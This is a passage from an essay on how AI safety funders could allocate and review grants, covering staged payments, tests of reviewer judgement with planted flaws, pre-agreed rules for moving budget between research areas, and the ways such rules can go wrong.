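Funding people on their record takes less work and catches applicants who don't finish what they start. But a record is only as reliable as the judgements behind it. Wentworth quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who argues that someone without taste can't pick a good designer from portfolios or awards. Relying on records also excludes newcomers. Hazell points to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers that was a side project by some students when it received its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019. It now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Hazell picked this example because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how often such grants succeed. For conceptual researchers,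 a record of accurate predictions may be more useful than a list of publications.

No funder could review every grant as thoroughly as Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI. Spending $1 billion in grants of $500,000 would take 2,000 grants. At 100 hours each, the reviews would take 200,000 hours, roughly two years of work for 60 people or four years for 30. A funder should therefore reserve thorough reviews for projects that other funders or AI developers will rely on, plus a few chosen at random to show what the quicker reviews miss.

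### Paying in stages

Grantmakers can make the second half of a grant depend on milestones, as Hazell notes. Suppose a project costs £1 million, has a 20 per cent chance of being sound, and would be worth £4 million to the funder if it is. Its expected benefit is £800,000, so it isn't worth funding all at once.

The funder could instead pay £200,000 for a first stage and the other £800,000 only if the project passes a review. If sound projects pass 70 per cent of the time and unsound ones 20 per cent, the overall chance of passing is 30 per cent. The expected cost is then £440,000 and the expected benefit £560,000, so the staged grant is worth making. But if sound and unsound projects are equally likely to pass, the funder loses £200,000 on average, the same as if it paid everything at the start. Staging helps only if the funder has learned more about whether the project is sound by the time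 of the review.

The milestone should therefore be something reviewers can judge. For an experiment, it could be a result on a test the researchers haven't seen. For a theory, it could be someone outside the group using a new definition to prove or predict something, which is better evidence of progress than reviewers finding the papers impressive.

Another condition is that other people also contribute. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) says that further increases would depend partly on MIRI finding enough outside support to keep Open Philanthropy's share to no more than half. Such support gives the funder independent evidence about the work only if the other donors judged it themselves rather than giving because Open Philanthropy did.

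### Testing the judges

A funder can also test how good its reviewers are, which requires hard-to-judge tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose two sources of such tasks.

One kind of test uses work that specialists find easy to judge and outsiders find hard. The specialists supply the answers, and researchers measure how much an AI critic, a debate or other help improves the outsiders' verdicts. A foundation's own staff could be the outsiders, reading a mixture of sound and flawed papers from a field they don't know, first alone and then with help. These tests work only where the specialists agree and are right.

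The other source is research that people finished after a model's training cut-off, much like the string theory results in Carlsmith's proposed experiment. Researchers could give an AI agent the notes and meeting records from partway through a project and compare how it continues with what the human team did. Older, weaker models have earlier cut-offs and so provide more cases. A funder could adapt the idea by showing reviewers the original proposals and asking them which projects succeeded. The collection would have to include abandoned projects, because a reviewer who approved everything would look excellent on a collection of only successes.

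Neither kind of test can show how people would judge an argument that no human could have produced. But a reviewer who fails these easier tests is unlikely to do better on harder ones.

The tests also need to include enough planted flaws. If reviewers find 80 per cent of 20 flaws, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. If they find 80 per cent of 100 flaws, it is about 8 points.

### Three rules for moving money

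People can agree more easily on what a result would mean before they know what the result is. The rules below are examples, and all their thresholds are assumptions. They start from the budget for the updated probabilities, which allocated 34 per cent to the oversight group, 25 per cent to interpretability, 17 per cent to formal and foundational work and 24 per cent to governance.

| Test | Threshold | Change in spending |
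|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with AI help look for flaws planted in safety arguments and in code | In two studies by separate teams, they find at least 80 per cent of the flaws in safety arguments, and do at most 10 points worse than with code | Move 8 per cent of the budget to the oversight group: 3 from governance, 3 from formal and foundational work and 2 from interpretability |
| Researchers repeat the test with a stronger model planting the flaws | The share found in safety arguments falls by at least 20 points, to below 50 per cent | Take 6 per cent of the budget from the oversight group and 1 from interpretability, and give 4 to governance and 3 to formal and foundational work |
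| An independent team tries to replicate 30 randomly chosen findings by AI researchers | Fewer than 21 hold up | Stop making new grants for automated research, and spend the money on tests of human judges until a later sample passes |

The first two shifts come from the logarithmic model, on the assumptions that passing the first test is three times as likely in the wide scenario as in either of the others, and that the decline in the second is three times as likely in the failure scenario. A funder who finds these results less informative should move less money. For a small funder, the new shares are again targets for the whole field.

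The third rule doesn't need the model. If 85 per cent of the findings would hold up, the chance that fewer than 21 of the 30 sampled do is only about 1 per cent, so the rule would rarely stop good research. If only half would hold up, the rule would stop the grants about 98 per cent of the time. A sample of five would make both kinds of mistake much more likely.

Each rule also needs a deadline and a named person to decide whether a result meets the threshold, preferably someone whose funding doesn't depend on the decision. Without a deadline, the money could stay where it is because nobody ran the test.

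### How these rules can go wrong

Researchers who know what a funder measures will work on improving that measure. If a grant depends on how many planted flaws people find, the researchers have a reason to plant easy ones. Nine of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot discussed their limitations, but a separate audit of alignment papers found that they almost never quantified the remaining risk. A funder who only required a limitations section would get one without learning much. It helps if a separate team writes the tests and keeps some secret.

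A more serious danger is that the measure determines what people study. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth complains that most AI safety researchers choose problems because they are easy, like a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* identifies a related dispute over how far research that looks good on measurable goals also helps with goals that are hard to measure. A funder who thinks such research helps little with the latter should keep some money outside the rules.

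Slow theoretical work needs that protection most. Suppose a sound theory takes eight years to show results, and at each earlier review it has a 75 per cent chance of keeping its funding. With a review every two years, it faces three reviews and has a 42 per cent chance of surviving them all. With a review every year, it faces seven, and the chance drops to 13 per cent. A funder could set aside a fixed share of its budget for long grants and use reviews in the first five years only to add money, not to take it away.

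But this also protects work that will never succeed. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for MIRI two or three years later without a stronger case for the research, but it didn't say what would count as one. In 2019, a committee recommended another $2.65 million over two years, though it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and a $7.7 million grant followed in 2020. MIRI later moved away from agent foundations. Sceptics can say that the 2016 reviewers were right, and supporters can say that the theory needed more time. If the funder and MIRI had agreed at the start on what would count as progress, they might have been able to tell which view was correct.

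When a funder can't judge the work and has no reason to expect that to change, it can withdraw gradually with an exit grant, which gives researchers time to find a funder who understands them better. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Research — Exit Grant* records a case from science policy in which Open Philanthropy gave an organisation $150,000 while it looked for other funders, because Open Philanthropy didn't feel able to evaluate its work properly.

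Shared assumptions among reviewers are harder to guard against, because the reviewers' agreement looks like strong evidence. *What just happened?* names Amodei and Christiano as leading figures in a newer approach to alignment, and both were among the four advisers who reviewed MIRI's work in 2016. This doesn't show that they were unfair, and Christiano was the most optimistic of the four about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that this might be because he understood the problem more deeply. But advisers who share an approach may make the same mistakes.

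Adding reviewers of the same kind helps less than it seems to. If their errors are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is r, then averaging n of them is as accurate as averaging

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, eight reviewers are worth only 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. Three reviewers with unrelated errors would do better than any panel of this kind, provided each is as accurate as the specialists. That is difficult to arrange in a young field, because people who don't share its assumptions often know less about the subject.
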